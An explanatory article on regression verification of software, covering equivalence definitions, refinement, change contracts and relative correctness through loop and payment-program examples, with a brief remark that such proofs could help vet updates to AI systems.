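# Verifying a modified program against its earlier version, and the case for vetting AI updates this way

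## Why compare a program with its earlier version

Regression verification is a branch of program verification that uses mathematical proof to establish how a new version of a program relates to an earlier one. Most often, the aim is to prove that both versions return the same outputs for the same inputs. A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Programmers constantly change software to repair it, extend it or speed it up, and Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, point out that undetected regressions cost most when they surface late or in software already in use. The same concern applies to an AI system that receives an update or rewrites part of its own code, because the new version may not behave acceptably everywhere the old one did.

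### A small change to a loop

Here are two versions of a short program. Both take whole numbers n and c and return a sum s.

```
old version                  new version

s = 0                        s = 0;  t = 0
for i = 0 to n-1:            for i = 0 to n-1:
    s = s + i*c                  s = s + t
                                 t = t + c
return s                     return s
```

The old version multiplies on every pass through the loop. The new one keeps a running term t and only ever adds, which may be faster. For n = 4 and c = 3 the runs go like this:

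| i | Old version adds i·c | Old s | New version adds t | New s | t after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 12 |

Both return 18. That settles the matter for one pair of inputs and leaves infinitely many others.

### The vocabulary of program proofs

A program's state is the set of values its variables hold at a given moment. For example, when the new version above finishes its second pass, its state includes i = 1, s = 3 and t = 6. A precondition is a requirement on the state before a piece of code runs, such as n ≥ 0, and a postcondition is a claim about the state afterwards, such as s = 18.

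A Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, is a piece of code with a precondition before it and a postcondition after it. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. The triple {x > 3} x := x + 1 {x > 4} means that if x is above 3 when the assignment starts, and the assignment finishes, then x is above 4 at the end. A program that runs forever satisfies every triple, because it never reaches an end state that could violate the postcondition.

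A contract attaches a precondition and a postcondition to a whole function, so that other code can use the function without depending on its internal details. Eiffel Software, whose programming language has contracts built in, compares this to a deal between a homeowner and a telephone company. The client, here the calling code, must meet the precondition and in return is guaranteed the postcondition. For a square-root function, the caller must pass a non-negative number, and the function must return a number whose square is the input.

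A loop can't be checked pass by pass when the number of passes depends on the input. The usual solution is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves, so it is still true when the loop stops. For the old version above, s = c·i(i−1)/2 is true at the start of each pass. Once i has reached n, s = c·n(n−1)/2, which is again 18 for n = 4 and c = 3.

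The verifier passes the resulting logical formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a formula over numbers, arrays and functions true. Verifiers use the solver to search for counterexamples. To check the triple above, the solver looks for an integer x that is above 3 while x + 1 is not above 4. There is none, so the triple holds. If the postcondition had been x > 5, the solver would have returned x = 4, giving the programmer a concrete counterexample.

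### Testing, full verification, and the old version as specification

Most programmers check a change by regression testing. They keep a list of inputs and the program's earlier outputs (for the loop, inputs 4 and 3 give output 18), run the new version on those inputs and look for differences. *Regression Verification*, a 2005 position paper by Strichman and Godlin, describes this as reasoning by induction: programmers check an initial version while it is still simple, then check that each newer version gives the same output as the one before. If an output differs, a person decides whether the difference is a bug or a legitimate change, and updates the list if the change is legitimate. The method requires no specification and no deep understanding of the code, which largely explains its popularity.

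Testing can check only a finite list of inputs. Suppose a programmer, while rewriting the loop, also caps it at 1,000 iterations. Every test with n up to 1,000 still passes, but for any larger n the result is wrong unless c is zero. A careful tester might try a large n, but in a program with hundreds of functions, someone has to think of the right large value or unusual combination every time.

Full functional verification covers every input by proving that the new program, taken alone, satisfies a specification. Here, the specification could be the triple with precondition n ≥ 0 and postcondition s = c·n(n−1)/2. Someone has to write that formula, which is easy for this loop but not for most real code. Strichman and Godlin considered it unrealistic to expect programmers on industrial-size projects to specify anything beyond simple assertions (single conditions that must hold at one point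 in the code). They argued that large parts of real code have no natural description in high-level properties, and that saying precisely what a piece of code should do is often at least as complicated as writing it.

Regression verification also covers every input, but it uses the old version in place of the formula. The proof must show that the two loops return the same s for all n and c, and nobody has to know what that s is. Beckert and Ulbrich write in their survey, *Trends in Relational Program Verification*, that the compared programs "serve as specification of each other". They call such a property relational, meaning that it compares a run of one program with a run of another, whereas a functional property applies to each run separately.

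Comparing two versions can be useful even when they don't always give the same result. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, mention the common case in which a programmer adds an option that changes the result of a computation. The useful theorem is then that the program behaves as it did before whenever the option is off.

Tests are still useful. Felsing and colleagues stress that testing can do things a proof of this kind cannot, such as measuring performance or running the program together with the software and hardware beneath it. If the programmer rewrote the loop for speed, for example, a proof of equal outputs would not show whether it got any faster.

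### Three reasons why the comparison can be easier

In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman (2013) give three reasons why reasoning about two programs is often less work than reasoning about one.

The one they put first follows from the last few paragraphs: the comparison avoids the problem of specifying what the program should do.

The task also breaks up into small pieces. A program consists of functions that call one another, and a typical edit leaves most of them unchanged. A tool can pair each old function with its new counterpart and prove the pairs equivalent, starting with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it can ignore the code inside those functions. In 2005, Strichman and Godlin said they aimed to make the effort depend only on the differences between the versions, including how a change spreads to other parts of the program, rather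 than on the size of the programs. They had a precedent in hardware, where engineers consider it easier in practice to check that two circuits are equivalent than to check that one circuit has a given property.

The remaining reason is that comparing two versions makes it easier to find invariants, which are the hard part of most program proofs. The invariant s = c·i(i−1)/2 took some insight, and finding one for a more complicated loop might take days. When comparing two versions, a tool can try an obvious candidate without human help, that matching variables have equal values at matching moments. Felsing and colleagues observe that this candidate is enough to show that a loop is equivalent to a copy of itself, regardless of what the loop computes. The proof for the example pair also needs the fact that t equals i·c, because t has no partner in the old version, but it doesn't need the closed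 formula for s. This reason seems to have been added later. In his talk *Regression Verification*, which he also gave at the CAV verification conference in 2009, Strichman offered "at least two reasons", and they were the other two.

These reasons describe typical cases, and no theorem guarantees that comparison is easier. Godlin and Strichman write only that it "has the potential of being easier in practice". Nine years later, Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, still say that people believe it to be easier for closely related programs. The advantage depends on how closely related the programs are. Beckert and Ulbrich give the example of mergesort and bubblesort, which produce the same sorted list in entirely different ways. Describing how their intermediate states correspond would be harder than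 proving separately that each one sorts. The same may well be true of a program and its complete rewrite.

Strichman and Godlin listed the ideal gap between two versions among their open problems, because a larger gap means fewer proofs but a less effective comparison.

### Faults that both versions share

Suppose the author of the loop meant to add up c, 2c, 3c and so on up to n·c, but started counting at 0 by mistake. For n = 4 and c = 3, the right answer would be 30, but both the old and new versions return 18. The proof that they agree on all inputs still succeeds.

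Sayedoff and Strichman concede that equivalence to an earlier version is a weaker notion of correctness than a functional specification provides, since the earlier version may have had the same problems. They argue that the method may still work on large programs for which full verification is not feasible, and on programs that have no specification or whose assertions cover only a small part of what they do. Regression testing has the same weakness. If a test list records the wrong output, 18, as the expected one, a program that repeats the mistake will pass the test, just as it would pass an equivalence check.

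A proof of equivalence is like the inductive step in a proof by induction: it gets from one version to the next, but the starting point has to be established separately. If someone has already proved that the old loop returns the intended sum, the equivalence proof extends that result to the new loop. If the old version has only run for ten years without complaints, that record is the only evidence that the new version is correct. This limitation matters more for AI systems, whose earlier versions have rarely been proved correct. The requirements are less clear when the property of interest concerns more than the final output. Strichman and Godlin left open which variables one would have to follow from version to version to be sure that a property of an early version survives.

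### Why no tool can decide every pair

Program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they ever return different results. To see why, take any program P and any input to it. Let version A return 0 immediately, and let version B run P on that input and then return 1. B returns a result only if P halts, so A and B return different results exactly when P halts. An algorithm that could determine equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore also determine whether any program halts on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

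Full functional verification is undecidable too, so the undecidability of equivalence is no reason to prefer it. The result rules out only a method that succeeds on all pairs of programs, not one that succeeds on many and sometimes gives up. In 2005, Strichman and Godlin proposed bringing the problem within reach of existing tools by not requiring completeness, the guarantee of finding a proof whenever the versions are equivalent. The method must still be sound, meaning that whenever the tool reports "equivalent", the versions are equivalent. A programmer who gets no answer has lost some computing time and falls back on tests.

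We can also make the question decidable by limiting the runs it covers. If every loop runs at most k times, recursive calls nest at most k deep, and each variable has finitely many possible values, there are only finitely many runs to check. Of six notions of equivalence that Godlin and Strichman defined in 2008, only this bounded one is decidable. But a proof of bounded equivalence doesn't cover pass k + 1, which is where the loop with the hidden cap would go wrong.

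Real edits look nothing like A and B above, but tools also succeed on nontrivial pairs. Felsing and colleagues compared a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n by calling itself with a version rewritten to carry the running total as an extra argument. The two versions add the numbers in opposite orders. An SMT solver found the statement that links them in about three seconds, with no hint from a person. The timing should be read cautiously, because the program was small and used idealised integers, and the method assumes that both versions always terminate.

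### Where the idea comes from

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software*, a lecture at the Collège de France, traces proofs about programs to three papers: Turing's "Checking a large routine" of 1949, Robert Floyd's "Assigning meanings to programs" of 1967 and a 1969 paper by Hoare. Veitsman (2016), in *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, cites work on program equivalence from 1964. For decades, though, researchers treated equivalence mostly as a challenge for theorem provers, with tasks like showing that quicksort and mergesort give the same output, and made no use of any similarity between the programs. In 2004 Nick Benton published a version of Hoare's logic that deals with two programs at once. Strichman and Godlin presented their position paper at a conference in Zurich in October 2005. In their 2008 article they reported that Intel was already using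 equivalence proofs to check its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, for backward compatibility, provided that the code contained no loops or recursion. In 2011, as Beckert and Ulbrich recount, Gilles Barthe and colleagues showed how to merge two programs into one that an ordinary verifier can handle.

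## What it means for two versions to behave the same

The old and new loops that compute s return the same result for every n and c, but the new one has an extra variable t and may run faster. Whether they count as equivalent depends on the definition, and researchers use several. The choice of definition matters most when a program can hang or when its result can vary from run to run.

A small payment program shows the differences better than the loops do. The old version pays a request if the balance covers it and refuses it otherwise. The new version also refuses every request above 100. If the balance is 200 and the request is for 150, the old version pays and the new one refuses.

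### Six definitions and their order

In their 2008 article, Godlin and Strichman list six notions of equivalence. In the table below, Old(x) ⇓ y means that the old version, started on input x, can stop and return y.

| Notion | Requirement, for every input x |
|---|---|
| Partial equivalence | If Old(x) ⇓ y and New(x) ⇓ z, then y = z |
| Mutual termination | Old stops on x if and only if New stops on x |
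| Reactive equivalence | Given the same sequence of inputs, both emit the same sequence of outputs |
| k-equivalence | Runs on x give the same output if every loop makes at most k passes and recursive calls nest at most k deep |
| Total equivalence | Partial equivalence holds, and both versions stop on x |
| Full equivalence | Partial equivalence and mutual termination both hold |

Total equivalence implies full equivalence, because two programs that always stop also stop on the same inputs. Full equivalence is partial equivalence plus mutual termination, so it implies both. Neither of those implies the other. For example, the two payment programs always stop, so they mutually terminate, but they give different results for the request for 150. Full equivalence doesn't imply total equivalence. If the programmer had written both loops to stop only when i equals n, both would run forever on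 a negative n, but they would still be fully equivalent.

Partial equivalence implies k-equivalence for any k, because k-equivalence compares fewer runs. The converse holds only if the programs are k-equivalent for every k, since two runs that both stop may have made any finite number of passes and calls.

### When the new version hangs

According to Sayedoff and Strichman, partial equivalence is the most commonly used of these definitions. It ignores inputs on which either version never returns an answer. Suppose a careless edit makes the payment program loop forever on any request above 100 and changes nothing else. The two versions are still partially equivalent, because their answers match on every request where both return one. By the same definition, a program that loops forever on every input is partially equivalent to every program.

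Mutual termination closes the gap. Elenbogen (2014), in *Proving Mutual Termination of Programs*, shows that it is also undecidable, but argues that in many cases a tool can prove it more easily than it can prove termination. One example is a pair of functions based on the Collatz process, which halves an even number, replaces an odd number a by 3a + 1, and repeats until it reaches 1. One function counts the even numbers along the way. The other counts the odd ones, and computes the number after an odd a as 6(a/2) + 4, which equals 3a + 1 because a/2 is rounded down to (a − 1)/2. Both functions go through the same numbers, so either both stop or neither does. This can be shown without knowing whether the process always ends, which mathematicians have tried for decades to prove. The functions return different counts, so they mutually terminate without being partially equivalent.

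For an update, the main concern is usually that the new version might hang on an input the old one answered, since a customer would then lose something. Hardly anyone would object if it answered an input on which the old one hung. Beckert and Ulbrich use "mutual termination" to mean only that the second program stops whenever the first does. Ciobâcă, Lucanu and Buruiană (2020), in *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs*, also require the results to match. In their definition, one program "fully simulates" another if, for every run of the other that stops, the first has a run on the same input that stops with a matching result.

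### Different meanings of partial equivalence

"Partial equivalence" sometimes has a different definition from the 2008 one. *Regression Verification for Multi-threaded Programs*, by Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman, defines R(P) as the set of all pairs (x, y) for which program P can return y on input x, written P(x) ⇓ y. It calls two programs partially equivalent if R(Old) = R(New).

The payment program that hangs above 100 separates the two definitions. For a balance of 200 and a request for 150, R(Old) contains a pair with the output "paid", while R(New) contains no pair for that input at all. The sets differ, so the versions are not partially equivalent in this sense, although they are in the 2008 sense. Full simulation of the old version by the new one gives a third verdict when an edit repairs a hang:

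| Change | Agree where both stop (2008) | New agrees wherever Old stops | R(Old) = R(New) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hangs where Old answered | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| New answers where Old hung | Holds | Holds | Fails |

For deterministic programs, which return at most one output per input, R(Old) = R(New) means full equivalence, because the inputs that appear in the set are exactly those on which the program stops. Anyone who reads that a tool has proved two versions "partially equivalent" therefore has to check the definition before concluding anything about whether they hang on the same inputs. Equality of sets is also transitive, as *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) observes, like any relation of the form "p and q have the same something". The 2008 relation is not transitive, so proving that each version in a chain of updates is equivalent to the one before it does not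 prove that the last is equivalent to the first.

Crashes raise the same problem. *PEQcheck* (2021), a technical report on checking equivalence, compares only runs that terminate normally. If the new payment program fails an assertion on a request for 150, that run is left out, and the two versions can still count as equivalent. Beckert and Ulbrich instead give a failed assertion a separate final state, err. The old program's run then ends in a state with "paid" and the new program's run ends in err, so the versions are not equivalent.

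### Programs that never stop

An operating system or a payment server is supposed to run until someone switches it off, so definitions of equivalence based on a final result are useless for such programs. Two programs that never stop are partially equivalent, since neither returns anything, and they mutually terminate, since neither terminates on any input. Under these definitions, a payment server that answers every request is fully equivalent to one that reads requests forever and never answers.

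Reactive equivalence compares the outputs that programs emit as they run. If out(P, a) is the sequence that P emits when it reads the input sequence a, then Old and New are equivalent when out(Old, a) = out(New, a) for every a. Two sequences are equal if they have the same length, which may be infinite, and match at every position. Suppose the balance is 300 and the server receives requests for 40, 150 and 30. The old version emits paid, paid, paid, and the new one emits paid, refused, paid, so they are not equivalent. If the new version hung on the second request instead, it would emit only "paid", which also differs from the old version's output.

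Godlin and Strichman describe reactive equivalence as a generalisation of partial equivalence and mutual termination. This is strictly true only if the sequence includes stopping as a final event. Otherwise, a program that emits "paid" and stops would be reactively equivalent to one that emits "paid" and then loops in silence. With that convention, reactive equivalence implies full equivalence, but the converse is false, as the server that never answers shows.

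### Slower, or short of memory

None of the six definitions covers running time or memory use. A new version that returns every old result but takes a thousand times longer is still equivalent to the old version under every definition by which the old version is equivalent to itself. The same is true of a new version that fails to release memory, as long as the proof assumes that memory never runs out. On a real machine, memory does run out, and this changes the results.

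Ciobâcă and colleagues demonstrate this with two functions, f and F, much like the pair that Felsing and colleagues compared. Both add the numbers from 1 to n, but only F keeps a running total. For n = 3, f leaves the additions "3 plus", "2 plus" and "1 plus" unfinished until the inner calls return. Each unfinished addition takes up space on the stack, the area of memory that holds unfinished calls. F can work in constant space. When they compiled f without optimisations on a Windows laptop, it overflowed the stack from n = 43,340 onwards. F, compiled with the optimisation that reuses stack space, never overflowed it.

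They solve this by including the stack limit in their model of the machine. Their method proves f and F equivalent when the stack is unbounded, and correctly fails to when it is bounded. They also prove that f on the unbounded machine is equivalent to F on the bounded one, so F gives, within realistic limits, the answers f would give with unlimited memory. An engineer could look for memory leaks in the same way, by modelling a machine with limited memory and treating exhaustion as a crash.

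A verifier could account for running time by adding a step counter to each program and comparing the counters at the end. Requiring equal counts would rule out every improvement in speed, including the one that motivated rewriting the loop. The sensible requirement is therefore an inequality rather than a form of equivalence, for example that the new version takes at most twice as many steps as the old one.

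### Results that depend on scheduling

A multithreaded program consists of several sequences of instructions, called threads, that run side by side and share variables. A scheduler determines which thread runs next, and the programmer can't predict the order. As a result, the program can be nondeterministic, meaning it can return different outputs for the same input.

In an example from Chaki and colleagues, shown here with simpler variable names, an edit swaps two lines of one thread. All variables start at 0, and the outputs are p and q.

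```
old thread 1      new thread 1      thread 2 (unchanged)

a = y             x = 1             b = x
x = 1             a = y             y = 2
p = a             p = a             q = b
```

In a program with a single thread, the swap would make no difference, because the two lines don't affect each other. With two threads, these are the possible results:

| p | q | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
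| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Possible |
| 2 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 2 | 1 | Impossible | Possible |

The program can end with q = 1 only if thread 2 reads x after thread 1 has set it to 1. In the old version, thread 1 has already read y by then, while y was still 0, so p is 0. In the new version, thread 1 can set x to 1 and then pause while thread 2 reads x and sets y to 2. Thread 1 then reads 2 from y, and the program ends with p = 2 and q = 1.

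The 2008 formula for partial equivalence doesn't work for such programs. If the old version is compared with itself, one run can return (0, 1) and another (2, 0), but the formula requires the results to be equal. Chaki and colleagues write that by this standard a nondeterministic program "is not even equivalent to itself", and they quote Lee's remark that with threads "there is no useful theory of equivalence". They therefore compare sets of possible results. Every program has the same set as itself, and swapping the lines breaks equivalence because it adds (2, 1) to the set.

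A proof that R(Old) = R(New) doesn't rule out an occasional deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. Runs that hang contribute nothing to R(P), so the set of results stays the same if the new version returns the old result under most schedules and hangs under a few.

Equivalence checking can also find leaks of private information by comparing a program with itself, a use Lopes and Monteiro mention in *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*. The two copies receive the same public input but may receive different private input. If their visible outputs can then differ, the private input affects them.

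### Refinement

Equal sets are often too strict a requirement for nondeterministic programs. Beckert and Ulbrich give the example of an algorithm with the step "choose x such that x > 0", which a programmer later replaces with x := 5. The new program does only what the old description permitted, but it no longer does everything the description permitted. This relation is called refinement, and its formula is:

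```
for all x and z:  if New(x) ⇓ z, then Old(x) ⇓ z
```

For every run of the new version, some run of the old version starts from the same input and ends with the same output. Equivalently, the new version's set of input-output pairs, R(New), is contained in the old version's set, R(Old).

The words "there is" are essential because refinement requires only one matching old run. A statement about all pairs of runs would compare the new result, 5, with every result the old program could have produced, including 1, 2 and 3, and would fail at the first mismatch. This is why, as Beckert and Ulbrich point out, universal quantification alone cannot express refinement.

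Refinement is harder to prove than partial equivalence. Two runs that disagree are enough to refute partial equivalence, but refuting refinement requires a new run and an argument that no old run matches it, whatever choices the old program makes. In a doctoral thesis, Fedyukovich searches for matching runs by solving formulas of the form "for all, there exists". A construction called the asymmetric product serves the same purpose.

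In the thread example, the new version doesn't refine the old one, because (2, 1) was impossible before. The reverse edit would be a refinement, because it would remove (2, 1) and add no new outcomes. In the payment example, a version that refuses to pay 150 from a balance of 200 doesn't refine an old version that always pays it, though it would refine a description that permits either answer. When the old code is deterministic and the change is deliberate, the programmer needs a different relation, such as conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only on stated inputs, or relative correctness, which requires that no new failures appear.

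Refinement also misses some faults. A program that never stops refines every program, because it has no finished runs to match, so a proof of refinement should come with a proof of termination. Refinement also lets the new version drop possible results, even when the program needs them to vary. If the old program picks a random encryption key and the new one always picks the same key, every new run matches some old run, but anyone who learns the key can read every message.

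### Choosing what counts as observable

All these definitions refer to "outputs", and someone has to decide what those are. Lopes and Monteiro make the choice explicit. Each program P has a set Out(P) of observable variables, which must be the same for both versions. If the versions start in the same state and both stop, in states σ₁ and σ₂, the requirement is

```
σ₁ ↓ Out(Old) = σ₂ ↓ Out(New)
```

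where the arrow means "keep only the values of these variables". For the two loops, Out contains only s, and they are equivalent. Godlin and Strichman mention older definitions that also require both programs to have the same set of variables. Under those, the loops are not equivalent, because only the new one has t.

Now suppose a programmer adds one line to the old payment program, so that it writes each payment to a log. With a balance of 100 and a request for 40, the two versions end like this:

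| Version | Decision | Balance | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the log line | Paid | 60 | Empty |
| With the log line | Paid | 60 | "Paid 40" |

If Out contains only the decision and the balance, the versions are equivalent on every request, provided that writing to the log always succeeds. If Out also contains the log, they differ on every payment and agree only on refusals.

Including the log makes the proof fail over a change the programmer intended, but leaving it out would let the proof succeed even if the new line wrote the customer's card number to a file anyone could read. A compromise is to compare variables separately, as *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) does by defining when two pieces of code compute a given variable equivalently. The programmer can then prove that the decision and the balance are unaffected and inspect the log by hand.

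Sometimes the two versions record the same result in different places. For example, one might store it in a global variable while the other returns it. To handle this, Ciobâcă and colleagues have the user list the pairs of final states that count as equal. The proof then depends on that list, and a list that includes too many pairs could hide a real difference.

A programmer who writes a library function doesn't know which of its effects other programs rely on. Contextual equivalence, which Beckert and Ulbrich describe, covers this case by requiring the two versions to behave equivalently inside every possible surrounding program. If Q[P] is a program Q with P inserted, then Q[Old] and Q[New] must have the same possible results for every Q. The log line passes this test only if no surrounding program can read the log. If one can open the file and return its line count, the two versions are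 not contextually equivalent, even if no existing program does so.

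## Contracts that state what may change

Most edits are supposed to change what a program does. *Differential and cross-version program verification* (Lahiri, 2015) lists questions that programmers ask after an edit, such as whether a bug fix has caused a regression and how a new feature affects the existing ones. Checking for full equivalence can't answer either question, because a correct bug fix changes the result on the inputs that used to go wrong. In another talk, *Differential program verification*, Lahiri observes that individual procedures rarely stay equivalent even under refactoring, which usually means restructuring code without changing its behaviour.

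A relational contract specifies how the inputs and outputs of two versions of a program relate. The programmer can use it to state which differences are intended and have a verifier look for any others.

### Agreement on part of the inputs

The simplest relational contract requires equal results only on inputs that meet some condition C. This is called conditional equivalence:

```
for all x, y and z:  if C(x), Old(x) ⇓ y and New(x) ⇓ z, then y = z
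```

If C holds for every input, this is the 2008 definition of partial equivalence. If C is "the new option is off", this is the theorem that Godlin and Strichman wanted for programs with an added option. *Software Change Contracts* (Yi, Qi and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar case from Ant, a tool for building Java programs. An edit added a true-or-false parameter, cs, to a function that looks up files. Whenever cs is true, the function should find the same file as before.

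C can also refer to what the old version did. For a change that fixes a crash, C might be "the old version finished without crashing". The new version may then do anything on inputs that crashed the old version, but it must return the old result on all others.

The payment programs are conditionally equivalent if C is "the request is at most 100". But this condition doesn't limit what happens to larger requests, so the new version could pay out ten times the amount requested and still pass.

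### A contract for the payment program

To limit what happens above 100, the contract has to compare the two outputs even where they differ. Let the output be the amount paid, with 0 for a refusal. For every balance and every non-negative request, the contract is:

```
A:  if the request is at most 100, then New = Old
B:  New ≤ Old
```

The intended edit satisfies both clauses. Up to 100, the extra refusal never applies. Above 100, the new version pays 0, while the old one pays either 0 or the full request. Here are three faulty edits, each with an input that exposes the fault:

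| Faulty edit | Balance | Request | Old pays | New pays | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests of exactly 100 too | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Fails | Holds |
| Pays requests above 100 without checking the balance | 120 | 150 | 0 | 150 | Holds | Fails |
| Sets the limit at 1,000 instead of 100 | 200 | 150 | 150 | 150 | Holds | Holds |

Neither clause catches the wrong limit. Both restrict what the edit may change but don't require any change, so a new version that behaves exactly like the old one always satisfies them. Adding a clause that New must be 0 for requests above 100 would fix this.

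Restricting both clauses to non-negative requests also lets a programmer fix a bug in the old version. That version accepts a request for −50, since the balance covers it, and "pays" −50, which adds 50 to the balance. If a programmer later fixes this by refusing negative requests, the output rises from −50 to 0. This change would violate both clauses if they covered negative requests. However, the restriction would also allow an edit that pays out 1,000 in response to a request for −50.

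### Change contracts

Clause B relates the new output to the old one, and Yi and colleagues built a specification language for Java around such relations. They call a specification in it a change contract. A simple one is "whenever in is above 0, out′ = out + 1", where in is the input, out is the old version's output and out′ is the new version's. The condition can also depend on the old output, as in "whenever out is above 0, out′ = out + 1". An ordinary contract would have to give out′ as a function of the input, and that function may be complicated even when the change is simple.

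They illustrate this with a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to k − 1, and an edit that makes the loop include k. As with the loops that compute s, nobody has to find a formula for either sum. The change contract only has to state that the edit increases the result by k whenever k is at least 1.

These are the main parts of the language:

| Clause or expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| requires | Condition on the input, normally shared by both versions |
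| when ensured | Condition on the old version's result that marks a run whose behaviour should change |
| when signaled | The same for an old run that ended in an exception, Java's way of reporting an error |
| ensures, signals | What must be true when the new version finishes normally, or with an exception |
| preserves when | Condition under which both versions must give the same output |
| \prev(e) | The value of e in the old version |

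The payment edit needs only two clauses, where \result stands for the new version's output:

```
changed behavior
  requires request > 100;
  ensures \result == 0;
```

This contract catches all three faulty edits, including the one that refuses requests of exactly 100, although it doesn't mention them. It does so because the new version must satisfy the "ensures" clause on inputs where the contract declares a change, and by default must produce the same output as the old version on all other inputs. The programmer therefore describes only the change and gets conditional equivalence everywhere else.

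The "when signaled" clause is useful for bug fixes because a bug report usually describes a symptom, not the exact inputs that produce it. In one Ant bug, a reporting function failed with a particular error message on version 7 of Java when a security manager was active. Yi and colleagues put that message in the "when signaled" clause, so they didn't have to work out which inputs led to the error. The remaining clauses required the new version to finish without an exception and to produce the missing report file.

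There are two ways to check a change contract. The static checker combines both versions into one program (a product program) that runs them on the same input, and an SMT solver searches for an input that violates the contract. The dynamic checker generates random tests on which the old version meets the conditions for a change, then runs them on the new version and looks for violations. Like any testing, it can miss violations that its tests don't trigger.

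The researchers tested the language on sixteen final-year computing students who had attended one tutorial. The students wrote contracts, explained them in English and modified programs to match them. They answered 92 percent of the 13 questions correctly and took 53 minutes on average, which included the time spent on seven questions about themselves. This suggests that programmers can learn the language quickly, but it doesn't show that change contracts are easier than ordinary ones, because no group of students wrote ordinary contracts for comparison.

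The researchers tried the dynamic checker on ten changes to Ant. They already knew that four of these were faulty, and the checker found violations in all four. They ran the static checker 18 times on changes to Joda-Time, a Java library for dates and times. A run took 7.4 seconds on average, and the change contracts averaged 2.7 lines per function. Fourteen runs ended in a proof. Of the other four, one exposed a real regression, two correctly rejected outdated tests that the researchers had prepared, and one was a false alarm caused by a formula the solver couldn't handle.

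These figures exclude the ordinary contracts that the researchers often had to add, in one case 23 lines of them, to suppress other false alarms. The static checker can also miss some errors, such as arithmetic overflow, because the tool it is built on misses them.

### No new failures

Someone has to write a change contract for every intended change. Relative correctness avoids this by relying on assertions that are already in the code or that a tool can insert automatically. In *Differential Assertion Checking*, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) say that the new version has a differential error if, from some input, the old version can finish with every assertion satisfied and the new one can finish with an assertion violated. The new version is relatively correct if no such input exists.

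To look for differential errors, their tool replaces each assertion with code that sets a variable, `ok`, to false if the assertion fails. It then combines the two versions into one program, starts them in the same state, and tries to prove that if `ok` is true at the end of the old run, it is also true at the end of the new one.

Their main example is a function that copies text from one block of memory to another. The edit swaps two conditions in the loop:

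```
old:  while (source character is not 0) and (i < size - 1):  copy it
new:  while (i < size - 1) and (source character is not 0):  copy it
```

The program evaluates the conditions from left to right and stops at the first false one. So the old version reads the next source character before checking whether it should continue, and may read beyond the end of the source. Proving the new version safe on its own takes a surprising amount of work for such a short function, because someone has to specify how large each memory block is, how those sizes relate to "size", and what the loop preserves.

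The comparison needs none of this. Before every access to an address p, the tool inserts the assertion Valid(p). It leaves Valid undefined, so Valid can be true or false for each address. The assertion is useless for checking a single program, since any address might be invalid. But when the solver compares two versions, the new one can avoid a differential error only by staying within the addresses that the old one accesses. The proof succeeds for the edit above. With the versions swapped, the solver finds a counterexample in which size is 0 and the source address is invalid, since only the original version reads that address when size is 0.

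Lahiri and colleagues applied the method to five patches for buffer overflows, in which a program accesses memory beyond the end of a block. The code came from Apache, sendmail and madwifi, in extracts of roughly 20 to 50 lines. The tool proved all five patches relatively correct, and a person had to help only once, by stating that a loop index in the Apache example never decreases. In one of the sendmail patches, the corrected program resets a position counter to 0 when it reaches the limit, so the counters in the two versions stop matching. The proof instead uses the weaker fact that the new counter never exceeds the old one, and assumes that every position before a valid one is also valid.

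These proofs show that the patches don't access any new memory, but not that they remove the overflow. Yi and colleagues illustrate this with a patch that changes the test i ≤ MAX to i < MAX before reading position i of an array. The new version is relatively correct, but it can still read past the end of an array with fewer than MAX elements, as the old version did. Their checker reports a warning when given a change contract that requires the new version never to violate an assertion where the old one did.

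The payment program shows how much relative correctness can miss. Suppose the only assertion is that the balance is not negative after a payment. The edit that skips the balance check fails, since it can pay 150 from a balance of 120. The two edits with the wrong limit pass, and so does a version that refuses every request, because it never overdraws an account.

Like the 2008 form of partial equivalence, relative correctness ignores runs that hang and is not transitive. If version 1 passes its checks on some input, version 2 hangs on it, and version 3 fails them, both updates can still count as relatively correct.

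### Reporting only the new warnings

Relative correctness also helps shorten the list of warnings that a verifier produces. Many warnings are false alarms, issued because the verifier has no information about what inputs a function will receive. Lahiri and colleagues checked 127 faulty versions of seven C programs for attempts to use a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. When the tool checked each new version alone, it issued warnings for 110 of them. Comparing each version with its predecessor reduced this to 50. Assuming that called functions never fail reduced it to 22, but that assumption may be false and could hide real errors. The tool also checked only two passes of each loop.

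Commercial tools usually take a cruder approach. They save the warnings for the old version and hide any new warning that matches a saved one, for example in type and line number. Suppose a programmer inserts a faulty assertion on line 20, which moves an older faulty one to line 21. A tool that matches line numbers will hide the new warning and report the old one again.

*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) proposed saving conditions instead of warnings. The method analyses the old version and infers conditions on its inputs and on the values it gets from other functions. It then adds these conditions to the new version as assumptions and reports only the warnings that remain.

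The meaning of the result depends on whether the condition is sufficient or necessary. If a sufficient condition holds, the old version passes all its checks. A necessary condition holds in every run in which the old version passes them all, so if it is false, the old version fails at least one.

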